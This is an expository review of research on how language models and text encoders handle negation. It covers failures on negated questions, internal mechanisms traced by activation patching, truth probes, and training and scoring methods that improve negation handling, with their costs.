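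Mistaking "not" for a typing error is unlikely to explain all the failures, because models also failed on phrases such as "by no means", which nobody types by accident. Kim and colleagues built a small set of questions with randomly chosen negation cues, including "by no means", "never" and "hardly". Compared with plain "not" questions from the same source, the failure score on open questions changed by about 1 percentage point for three models and rose by 5.5 points for Llama. The models may still have assumed that the question was garbled in some other way.

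The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because "Which team did not win the first Super Bowl?" is a normal quiz question when it comes with a list of options. If odd wording were the main problem, the options should have reduced repetition of the original answers, but Llama and Mistral repeated theirs about twice as often with options as without them. GPT-3.5's repetitions fell from 48% to 38% with options, so the explanation may differ between models.

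Kim and colleagues also cite the Qwen model's written reasoning as evidence against the idea that models treat negation as a typing error. Asked which player was not sent off in a football match, the trained model first identified the player who was, then took the "not" into account and named someone else. This shows that reasoning can lead a model to account for negation, but it doesn't explain why the untrained version did not.

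In another example, GPT-3.5 restated a negation in its written reasoning but gave an answer that contradicted it. It had to fill in the name of a Swedish actress who "didn't win" an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. Its reasoning first identified Ingrid Bergman as the winner, then noted that, according to the question, the actress did not win. It still answered "Ingrid Bergman". Written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes, but *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports internal components that process negation correctly in open models that often answer negated questions wrongly.

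The study by Yoon and colleagues gives no results for people answering the same questions, which would help to show how much of the failure comes from the questions. If 30% of people replied "Madrid", Claude Sonnet 5's 40% repetition rate would look much less like a failure to process negation than if almost nobody did.

Testers could also tell both people and models that the negation is deliberate. If a model then stopped repeating its original answers, it had probably misjudged what the user wanted. If it kept repeating them, it probably couldn't find an alternative or couldn't suppress the original answer. A hint about negation helped InstructGPT on most of the entailment tests, so this instruction might also make a large difference.

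The N400 results suggest that people's first expectations can ignore a "not" that they understand a moment later. Testers should therefore compare people's quick answers with those of models that respond immediately, and people's considered answers with those of models that reason first.

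## What happens inside a model when a sentence is negated

A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may have failed to encode the "not", or encoded it too weakly to change the answer. To find out which, researchers study open models, whose internal numbers they can record and change.

### Recording and swapping internal numbers

A language model splits its input into word pieces and keeps a vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 in Gemma 3 12B). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and each head divides its attention among the words so far in shares that add up to 100%. Neurons then adjust each word's vector separately. The model computes its next word from the vector at the last position in the prompt, so a "not" can affect the answer only if its influence reaches that position.

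To trace the influence, a researcher runs the model on both members of a minimal pair and records the internal numbers. The researcher then runs the negated question again, but replaces one part of the computation, such as the output of one head, with its value from the original question. If the model answers "Madrid" again, that part helped the negation change the answer. The researcher also replaces randomly chosen parts as a control, because any large disturbance might change the answer.

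Yoon and colleagues applied this method to four of the open models from their test of negated questions. They measured how far each replacement moved the model back towards its original preference:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{g_{\text{neg}}-g_{\text{swap}}}{g_{\text{neg}}-g_{\text{orig}}}$$

$g$ is the log-probability of the alternative answer minus that of the original answer. It is measured for the original question, the negated question, and the negated question with the replacement. Suppose $g$ is 2 with the "not" and −8 without it. A replacement that lowers $g$ from 2 to −0.5 gives a shift of only 25%, but the model prefers "Madrid" again because $g$ is now negative.

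### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues first studied cases where the model replaced its original answer with another of the right type. Their main results come from 1,540 such pairs in Gemma 3 12B.

In this model, "not" first changed the vectors of the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Undoing that influence had the most effect in layers 8 to 11, producing a shift of 15.1%. In layers 22 to 25, information from these words reached the last position, and undoing this step produced a shift of 21.9%. Other words in the prompt passed on about as much. The direct route from "not" to the last position had little effect, with a shift of 1.3%.

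At the last position, negation changed the vector in a similar way for different questions. At layer 22, the average cosine between each question's change and the mean change was 0.853. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the mean change from the vector, Gemma returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Questions about Spain, shirts and fathers-in-law share this change, so it cannot specify "Paris", and the later layers must use it as a signal to find an alternative.

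The same subtraction worked much less well outside the Gemma family. At one fixed layer per model and standard strength, it had these effects:

| Model | Original answer before subtraction | Original answer after subtraction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

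The choice of layer explains part of the difference. The table uses layer 24 for Llama, but the subtraction worked best at layer 13. In a smaller test at layer 14, Llama's shift was 21.0%, similar to Gemma's, but Llama still gave its original answer in only 21.3% of cases. Qwen's shift was still only 5.0% in a similar test at layer 16.

Yoon and colleagues describe three changes that occur after the signal reaches the last position. Heads that normally use "Spain" to look up "Madrid" attend less to "Spain". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports many cities at once and keeps the answer in the right category. Certain neurons then make a particular candidate, such as "Paris", more likely.

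Restoring five of these heads to their values for the original question gave a shift of 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Restoring 256 neurons gave 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Restoring both sets gave 35.2%, so together they account for only about a third of the effect.

The roles are also less distinct than the description suggests. One head that supports the whole category also suppresses the original answer. When the researchers removed its output, the original answer became about four times as probable on average, and the alternative became less probable. When they doubled the neurons' response to negation, the change worked by suppressing the original answer, "Madrid". Its probability fell by a factor of about 3,900, while that of the alternative, "Paris", also fell, by a factor of about 3.

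The neurons tended to favour similar candidates within a category, regardless of the original answer. This would explain why models so often repeat an answer that is also their usual reply to negated questions.

### When the change is too small

When the model failed to handle the negation, the same changes occurred but were weaker. For example, when the model succeeded, the share of one layer 31 head's attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% in the original questions to 8.6% in the negated versions. When the model failed, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. This head cannot be the main cause by itself, since restoring what it read from those words produced a shift of just 0.8%.

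Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the changes in cases where Gemma had repeated its answer. Removing what the selected heads took from words such as "Spain" reduced repetition from 100% to 94.9%, doubling the neurons' response reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. The remaining failures may depend on parts of the model outside the selected set, or may have a different cause.

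Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between two mechanisms. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, each with an affirmative version and a negated one such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of two endings. The models gave the right ending the higher probability for 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation moved the odds towards the right ending for the negated prompt. Even tiny shifts counted, but a model unaffected by the negation would not shift so consistently.

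Zhou and colleagues blame attention heads in the middle-to-late layers that promote the usual answer despite the negation. When they stopped heads from using the rest of the prompt, starting at a chosen layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. About a third of the answers were still wrong, and the gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each model on the same prompts.

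The two explanations may partly describe the same heads. A head that still retrieves "Madrid" after a "not" is a shortcut in one account and is not suppressed enough in the other. Neither study tested whether the components it found were the same as the other's.

### Agreement and disagreement between studies

*How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026) examined Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and found much the same process as Yoon and colleagues. Negation first changes the information about the relation, then reaches the last position in the middle-to-late layers, where the model pays less attention to the subject. The study concludes that the model does not handle negation through a separate step that reverses the answer at the end.

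Zhou and colleagues also found that Llama encodes negation early. By layer 4, they could tell with almost perfect accuracy from the vector for a phrase such as "amphibian" whether a "not" applied to it. Unlike Yoon and colleagues, they found that the model then mainly constructs a meaning for the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", and suppresses the original concept to a lesser extent.

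Their evidence comes from the ten words that each attention layer promoted most and the ten it suppressed most. A language model checked these words across nine layers. For more than 80% of prompts, it found at least one promoted word that fitted the negated phrase, but it found a suppressed word related to the original concept for only about 30%. These results may differ from those of Yoon and colleagues because the questions differ. "Not a gas" leaves few options, so a model can construct the opposite, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities.

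Other researchers have looked for negation with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, did little better than guessing on logical tasks and relied on which words were present. They tested Gemma 2 27B with invented words so that factual knowledge could not help. At layer 10, they found features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and they could reverse the model's treatment of negation by changing those features.

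Translation gives the clearest evidence that models register negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, calculated the average difference between the vectors of 150 negated sentences and those of their affirmative versions in each of four languages. Adding this difference to the vectors of a new affirmative sentence made six open models translate it as negated, and subtracting it from those of a negated sentence removed the negation. With English sentences, this worked in 77% to 99% of cases, while shifting the vectors in random directions typically worked in 0%. The difference calculated from English also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, though less reliably in some models.

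Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that Nguyen and colleagues could control in this way, even though subtracting a negation direction rarely restored its original answers in the question test. Nguyen and colleagues changed every word of the sentence and used two to six times the average difference, while Yoon and colleagues changed only the last position. The tasks also differ, because translating a sentence only requires keeping the "not", while answering a question also requires finding an alternative.

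Models register a negation cue more easily than they work out its scope. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave ten solved examples of each task to Qwen3-4B and the older, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They averaged the models' internal numbers from these examples, then inserted the average while the same model processed a prompt without examples. Among sentences the models had handled correctly with examples, this restored the ability to find the cue in about 90% of cases for GPT-J and 80% for Qwen, but the ability to find the scope in 0% to 50%.

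The output format accounts for some of the difficulty. With the ten examples, Qwen identified the scope correctly in 76.0% of sentences when it had to copy out the words, but in none when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. The only negation words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't", and they always came before the scope. The results suggest that the models lack a single reusable procedure for finding scope, but they don't show that the models ignore scope.

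### Reading "true" or "false" from a model

A truth probe is a small program that learns to classify a statement as true or false from the vector a language model computes for it. If the probe picks up how the model represents truth, it should still classify statements correctly when they contain "not".

Early probes often misjudged negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B using affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of affirmative scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would give about 50%, so the probes tended to give the answer that would have been right without the negation.

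Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation that uses two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the vector related to truth is then roughly

$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

The general direction $t_G$ records whether the whole statement is true, and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ records whether it would be true without its "not". For "Paris is not in Australia", $\tau$ is 1 because the statement is true, and $\tau p$ is −1 because "Paris is in Australia" is false.

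This explains how a probe can do worse than guessing. True and false affirmative statements differ along $t_G+t_P$, while negated ones differ along $t_G-t_P$. If a probe has learned the first direction, its scores separate true negated statements from false ones in proportion to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, it does no better than guessing on them. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier that uses both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

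Later work suggests that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction was the stronger of the two, and the probes worked on negated statements too.

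These results complicate an earlier comparison between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, and a later layer might have given a better result.

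Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of LLaMA 30B, so layer choice doesn't explain the original failure. Their probes may have learned too little about negation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that training on statements together with their opposites improved results on other negated statements. This may be because averaging $t_G+t_P$ and $t_G-t_P$ leaves only $t_G$. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to their training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, but they added just 550 to more than 16,000 affirmative statements.

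A successful probe shows that a model's vectors contain information about truth, but not that the model uses this information when answering. To show that, researchers have to change the vectors, as in the studies of negated questions.

### Comparison with people

The early layers of Llama 3.1 8B mainly represent whether a statement would be true without its "not", and later layers represent whether the whole statement is true. Studies of people have found a loosely similar order. *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) describes an experiment in which people first interpreted a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then moved towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it. "Not good", for example, would end up between "good" and "bad". The experiment, reported in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi,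 Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), also found this weakening of the adjective's meaning in brain activity. The comparison is limited because the steps in a model's computation don't correspond to moments in a person's reading.

Yoon and colleagues emphasise that the models handle negation differently from the way classical accounts say people do. In those accounts, people first represent what a sentence would mean without the negation, then use that meaning to work out what to exclude. The models instead weaken their retrieval of the original answer and promote a high-scoring answer, without reliably checking whether it is the one to exclude. A person who remembers that Paris is the capital of France can use that fact to rule Paris out, but a model that mostly suppresses retrieval of the fact has less information for excluding it.

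That contrast relies on published theories, since Yoon and colleagues didn't test people. They also note later evidence that people don't always process negation in two separate steps and can, when the context helps, take it into account as they form a sentence's meaning.

### Similarity or a weak correction?

Similarity does not explain these failures well in generative models, because the "not" leaves a usable trace inside them. Researchers can detect the negation in early layers, reverse it in translation and, in the Gemma models, often bring back the original answer by removing it. These results would be unlikely if a model repeated "Madrid" because it barely distinguished the two questions. Even when Gemma repeats its answer, the changes that normally produce an alternative are present in a weaker form.

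A weak correction fits this evidence better, and it also explains why models tend to repeat the answers they are most confident about. The two explanations may still share a cause in the training text. "Spain", "capital" and "Madrid" often occur together, which makes a language model's original answer strong and therefore hard to correct. Similarly, opposite statements occur in shared contexts, so a text encoder gives them similar vectors.

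The evidence for a weak correction is strongest for Gemma answering short factual and visual questions. A weak correction doesn't explain errors that come from an ambiguous question, such as "Is it not correct that…?", or from misjudging the scope of a "not". These studies haven't examined the internals of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. Both models also repeat many of their original answers, but their failures could have a different cause.

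## What training on negation repairs and what it costs

Training search models on extra negation examples tests two explanations for their failures. One is that a single vector cannot represent negation, in which case the extra training would not help. The rival explanation is that ordinary training data gives a model little reason to respond to a "not".

### Fine-tuning on NevIR

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original study, fine-tuning one model of each main type on NevIR's 948 training pairs. A bi-encoder's paired accuracy on the test pairs rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, and the cross-encoder MonoT5-base improved from 34.9% to 71.3%. ColBERT also reached about 50%. Mistral 7B, a language model that ranks both passages together, rose from 46.3% to about the same level as MonoT5-base.

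After fine-tuning, the bi-encoder still turns each text into a single vector without access to the other text, so this design can capture far more information about negation than it does after ordinary training. It is unknown whether it could reach a perfect score, because 948 pairs is a small training set and the cross-encoder also fell well short of 100%.

The gain came at a cost to ordinary search. The researchers measured this on 500 queries from MS MARCO, using mean reciprocal rank and counting only the first ten results. The bi-encoder and the cross-encoder both got worse as fine-tuning went on, but how much worse depended on which version of the model the researchers kept. The usual choice is the version with the highest paired accuracy on NevIR's development pairs. They also tried keeping the version with the best average of paired accuracy and MS MARCO score:

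| Model | Version kept | NevIR paired accuracy | MS MARCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | Best on NevIR | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Bi-encoder | Best average | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| Cross-encoder | Best on NevIR | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| Cross-encoder | Best average | 71.6% | 0.30 |

A search engine would score 0.06 if it put a correct result first for 6 queries in 100 and had none in the top ten for the other 94. Balanced selection more than tripled the bi-encoder's score but lowered its NevIR result by 1.2 points. It nearly doubled the cross-encoder's score with no such drop. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training too long on a narrow dataset, not from learning about negation.

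After fine-tuning, the bi-encoder was worse at matching exact terms. In one example, it favoured documents about other well-known people over documents about the person in the query. Training on NevIR may encourage this, because both passages in a pair usually share the same names and topic, so a model can ignore these and still rank the pair correctly. The ranker that Bian and colleagues trained only on NevIR pairs placed the right passages far down the list, and it probably had the same problem.

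Mistral's MS MARCO score stayed stable during fine-tuning, but that result rests on only 87 queries.

### Learning negation or learning the dataset

The bi-encoder, ColBERT and Mistral were each fine-tuned on NevIR and on ExcluIR, whose queries ask to leave something out, and improved only on the dataset they had trained on. This suggests that they did not learn how negation works in general. Only MonoT5-base also improved on the other dataset, whichever one it trained on. Training on both datasets together gave every model its best or nearly its best score on both.

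Three of the four models therefore seem to have learned something specific to each dataset. A model scores higher on NevIR by noticing small differences between nearly identical passages and higher on ExcluIR by lowering the rank of a document named in the query, and it can learn either skill without the other.

van den Elsen and colleagues credit MonoT5-base's success to its size and to the way it processes query and document together. Size is an unlikely explanation, because Mistral has about 30 times as many parameters. Mistral also processes the query and the passages together, so joint processing can't be the whole explanation either. With only one model of each type, the result may reflect something particular to MonoT5-base.

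Training on more varied negation produced a more general improvement. In 2025, Truong and colleagues trained MPNet, a general-purpose bi-encoder, without using NevIR or ExcluIR. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences in six ways and kept about 31,000 originals whose rewrites stayed close to them. Four of the rewrites negated the sentence by negating the verb, adding a word such as "no" or "never", adding an affix, or substituting an opposite, such as "grounded" for "flying". The other two hedged it with phrases such as "reportedly" or "it's not entirely clear". Contrastive training then moved each sentence closer to its hedged versions and away from its negated ones.

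| Test | MPNet | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (paired accuracy) | 8.1% | 40.6% |
| ExcluIR | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| General retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

The general average fell by only 1.7 points, which the researchers describe as maintaining similar performance. But performance on retrieval, the main use of a bi-encoder, fell by about a sixth, and gains in classification partly offset that drop in the average.

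The loss may occur because contrastive training labels a negated sentence as a mismatch, the same label it gives to a sentence on an unrelated topic. But a passage denying that a drug is safe is still about the drug's safety, so pushing it away from a passage that calls the drug safe can weaken the topic information that search depends on.

A comparison of training sets fits this explanation. MPNet scored 48.5 on a smaller group of retrieval tests. Training on the four kinds of negation without the hedges raised its NevIR score to 35.7% but lowered its retrieval score to 30.9. Training on the hedges with simpler negations from an existing dataset left the retrieval score almost unchanged at 48.8, but raised the NevIR score to only 9.8%. The varied negations therefore seem responsible for both the higher NevIR score and the lower retrieval score.

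One example suggests that the trained model did more than lower the similarity score of any sentence with a negation cue. Before training, MPNet's cosine similarity for "Global warming is real" was 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real." After training, the score with the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39 and the score with the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85, even though only the "no doubt" sentence contains "no".

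Truong and colleagues also turned their data into yes/no questions about whether two sentences have opposite meanings, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. Its NevIR score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, while its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 67.1%. Most of the math errors they examined were wrong calculations in correctly written equations. The drop in math may have little to do with negation, since 20 passes through one-word answers could weaken other skills whatever the questions were about.

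The starting score of 74.0% is surprising because a closely related Llama model scored only 29.7% on NevIR when van den Elsen and colleagues asked it to write out a ranking. Truong and colleagues asked theirs to choose document 1 or document 2. The difference in prompt or scoring apparently affected the score far more than the fine-tuning did.

### Repairs that leave the encoder unchanged

If an encoder's vectors already contain information about negation, it may be enough to use them differently. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this by giving some positions in the vector more weight than others. For each position $k$, Cao calculated how much it helped to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. With $\bar v_k$ as the average contribution over the training examples, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

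$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour the helpful positions. The encoder itself does not change.

On SemAntoNeg, the test that combines negation with antonyms, training on 200 examples raised the average accuracy of eight recent encoders from 59.2% to 73.7%. Training on a thousand raised it only to 75.2%. Because so few examples produced most of the gain, the vectors must already have contained much of the missing information. On the easier test built from the STS Benchmark, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, but the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

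The weights transfer poorly from one kind of negation to another. Weights learned from simple negations in the STS Benchmark improved the same eight encoders on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points. The weights may also reflect word overlap, since favouring positions that respond less to wording would also raise the score. Cao recommends using them only for tasks that depend on negation and using the ordinary vectors for everything else, so someone has to decide in advance which tasks depend on negation.

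Another approach changes only how a system combines its scores. The formula in *NSFL* subtracts what an excluded term adds to a document's score. *NSFL* reports that this raised paired accuracy on NevIR from 25.6% to 50.8%. The fine-tuned bi-encoder reached about the same level, though the encoders differ. Across encoders, paired accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points and per-query accuracy by 7 to 10.5 points. Paired accuracy can rise faster because correcting the one wrong ranking in a half-right pair raises paired accuracy twice as much as per-query accuracy.

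An older formula, the projection that Widdows proposed in 2003, sometimes works better than the new one. It removes the excluded term's direction from the query vector. *NSFL* tested both against ordinary scoring, using mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct result ranks above every incorrect one. In searches for images showing one object but not another, the projection scored 0.639, the new formula 0.514 and ordinary scoring 0.323. In text searches of the same form, the new formula scored highest at 0.075, followed by the projection at 0.067 and ordinary scoring at 0.050.

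Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, use a simpler penalty. A language model, GPT-4o mini, extracts the excluded part of the query, so a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport" gives "Dayton International Airport". The system then scores each document $d$ against both the full query $q$ and the excluded part $q_{\text{ex}}$:

$$S(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,q_{\text{ex}})$$

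Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers searched ExcluIR's full collection and recorded how often the wanted and the excluded document each appeared in the top five:

| Encoder | Penalty $\beta$ | Wanted document in top five | Excluded document in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% |
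| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0 | 94.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.3 | 93.8% | 43.5% |

A moderate penalty removes many excluded documents and almost no wanted ones, but the OpenAI encoder still returns an excluded document in the top five for more than half of the queries. With $\beta$ at 1, the excluded document appears for only 3.0% to 3.6% of queries across the four encoders tested, averaged over several list lengths, but the wanted document appears for only 77.9% to 83.5%. This is partly because a strong penalty also demotes wanted documents that mention the excluded subject in passing, such as a film's page that lists an actor the user wants to avoid.

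Both scoring methods need another step to identify what the query excludes, so they work around the encoder's weakness with negated queries but don't remove it. They also need the document vectors to differ. If an encoder gave "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" the same vector, no formula based on its scores could separate them. The gain on NevIR therefore suggests that encoders retain some of the difference between opposed passages.

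### Predicting whether a negation comes next

Tan and Blanco trained models further on negation before testing them on particular tasks. Their dataset, NegCue, contains more than 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia. In each example, the model predicts from one sentence whether the next contains a negation cue. For instance, a sentence about a gate locked from the outside might come before one in which someone did not manage to open it. The examples are split equally among three kinds of cue (affixes, single words and longer phrases), so the researchers can compare the effects of training on each.

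RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, gained the most on CondaQA, the reading test with four versions of each passage. The researchers fine-tuned it on CondaQA both with and without the extra practice. Practice with affixes raised its per-item accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, while practice with single words such as "not" raised it to 65.2% and practice with longer phrases to 65.4%. Its group consistency rose from 12.7% to 33.4%, still far below the human score of 81.6%. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which was not fine-tuned on CondaQA, improved only from 58.9% to 59.6%, a statistically insignificant change.

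A control experiment weakens the conclusion that RoBERTa's gain came from negation. The researchers trained the same models on sentences without negation, using a standard task of recognising which sentence follows another. They report that this training harms performance, as it did for the other three models. But RoBERTa rose from 54.1% to 63.9%, about 70% of its gain from training on affixes. Training on single-word negations added only another 1.3 points.

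RoBERTa may have gained more from affixes than from single-word cues because the affixes were more varied. NegCue has several times as many cues with affixes as single-word cues, and "not" makes up 42% of the single-word examples. When Tan and Blanco used six cues of each kind, with equal numbers of examples, the advantage of affixes in RoBERTa shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. In BERT and the two Llama models it grew from 0.5–1.8 points to 3–4 points, so variety does not explain the advantage there. Longer phrases did almost as well as affixes in the Llama models, and they helped both models most on the question-answering test NeQA.

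Some of the percentage gains also look better than they are. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters improved by 17.5% on a multiple-choice version of NevIR after practice with affixes, but its score rose from 43.1% to only 50.6%, and guessing gives 50%. All five of the study's main tests concern negation, so they don't measure whether the training harmed other abilities.

### Strengthening a correction the model already makes

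If a language model repeats "Madrid" because its correction for "not" is too weak, training could strengthen the correction without supplying a new answer. Yoon and colleagues designed Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) to do this. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word piece before it converts the scores into probabilities. Write $z$ for the logits after the original question and $z_{\text{neg}}$ for those after the negated question. ALiT exaggerates the difference:

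$$\tilde z=z+\beta\,(z_{\text{neg}}-z),\qquad \beta\ge 1$$

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 for the original question, and the negation changes them to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still ranks first. Doubling the change, with $\beta=2$, gives "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 8. The method uses the smallest $\beta$ that puts some alternative ahead by a set fraction of the original lead. If that fraction is one half, the original lead of 4 requires a new lead of 2, which $\beta=2$ just achieves. A more confident original answer therefore requires a stronger correction. Training then teaches the model to reproduce the exaggerated scores, with a penalty for changing its responses to questions without negation.

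The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from PopQA and tested it on new PopQA questions and the other five datasets. They compared ALiT with three established methods. Standard fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the answer to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

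| Method | Answer change rate, PopQA | Changed answers of the right type, PopQA | Answer change rate, other datasets | Changed answers of the right type, other datasets | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 77.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 77.0% |
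| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 54.0% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 77.4% |

DPO and unlikelihood training have the highest answer change rates, but about half of their new answers are of the wrong type, such as a person when the question asks for a city. Multiplying the two PopQA columns gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the model switched to an answer of the right type. That share is 96% for ALiT, 54% for unlikelihood training and 43% for DPO, compared with 58% for the untrained model.

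Standard fine-tuning matches ALiT on all these measures except for a slightly lower general score, but it taught the model to repeat the same few answers. Within each type of PopQA question, the model's most common answer made up 92% of its responses on average, compared with 13% for ALiT and 9% for the untrained model. This shortcut fails when the most common answer is the one to avoid. In those cases, standard fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, but it raised the rate from 53.2% to 94.8% in all other cases.

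Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the rates for both groups, to 40.2% when the favourite was the answer to avoid and 67.1% otherwise. These figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%, since an overall rate normally falls between the rates of its two groups. How well ALiT overcomes the preference for favourite answers is therefore uncertain.

ALiT's success supports the view that the model adjusts for negation in the right direction but too weakly, because ALiT's training targets come entirely from the model's own response to the negation. If that response had pointed towards unrelated words, exaggerating it would have produced answers of the wrong type. The improvement on other datasets is weaker evidence, because standard fine-tuning transferred to them just as well. The experiment also covers only one model.

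The answer change rate cannot detect a model that has learned to abandon its first answer whenever a question contains "not". Such a model would score 100%, but it would get "Which city, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain?" wrong.
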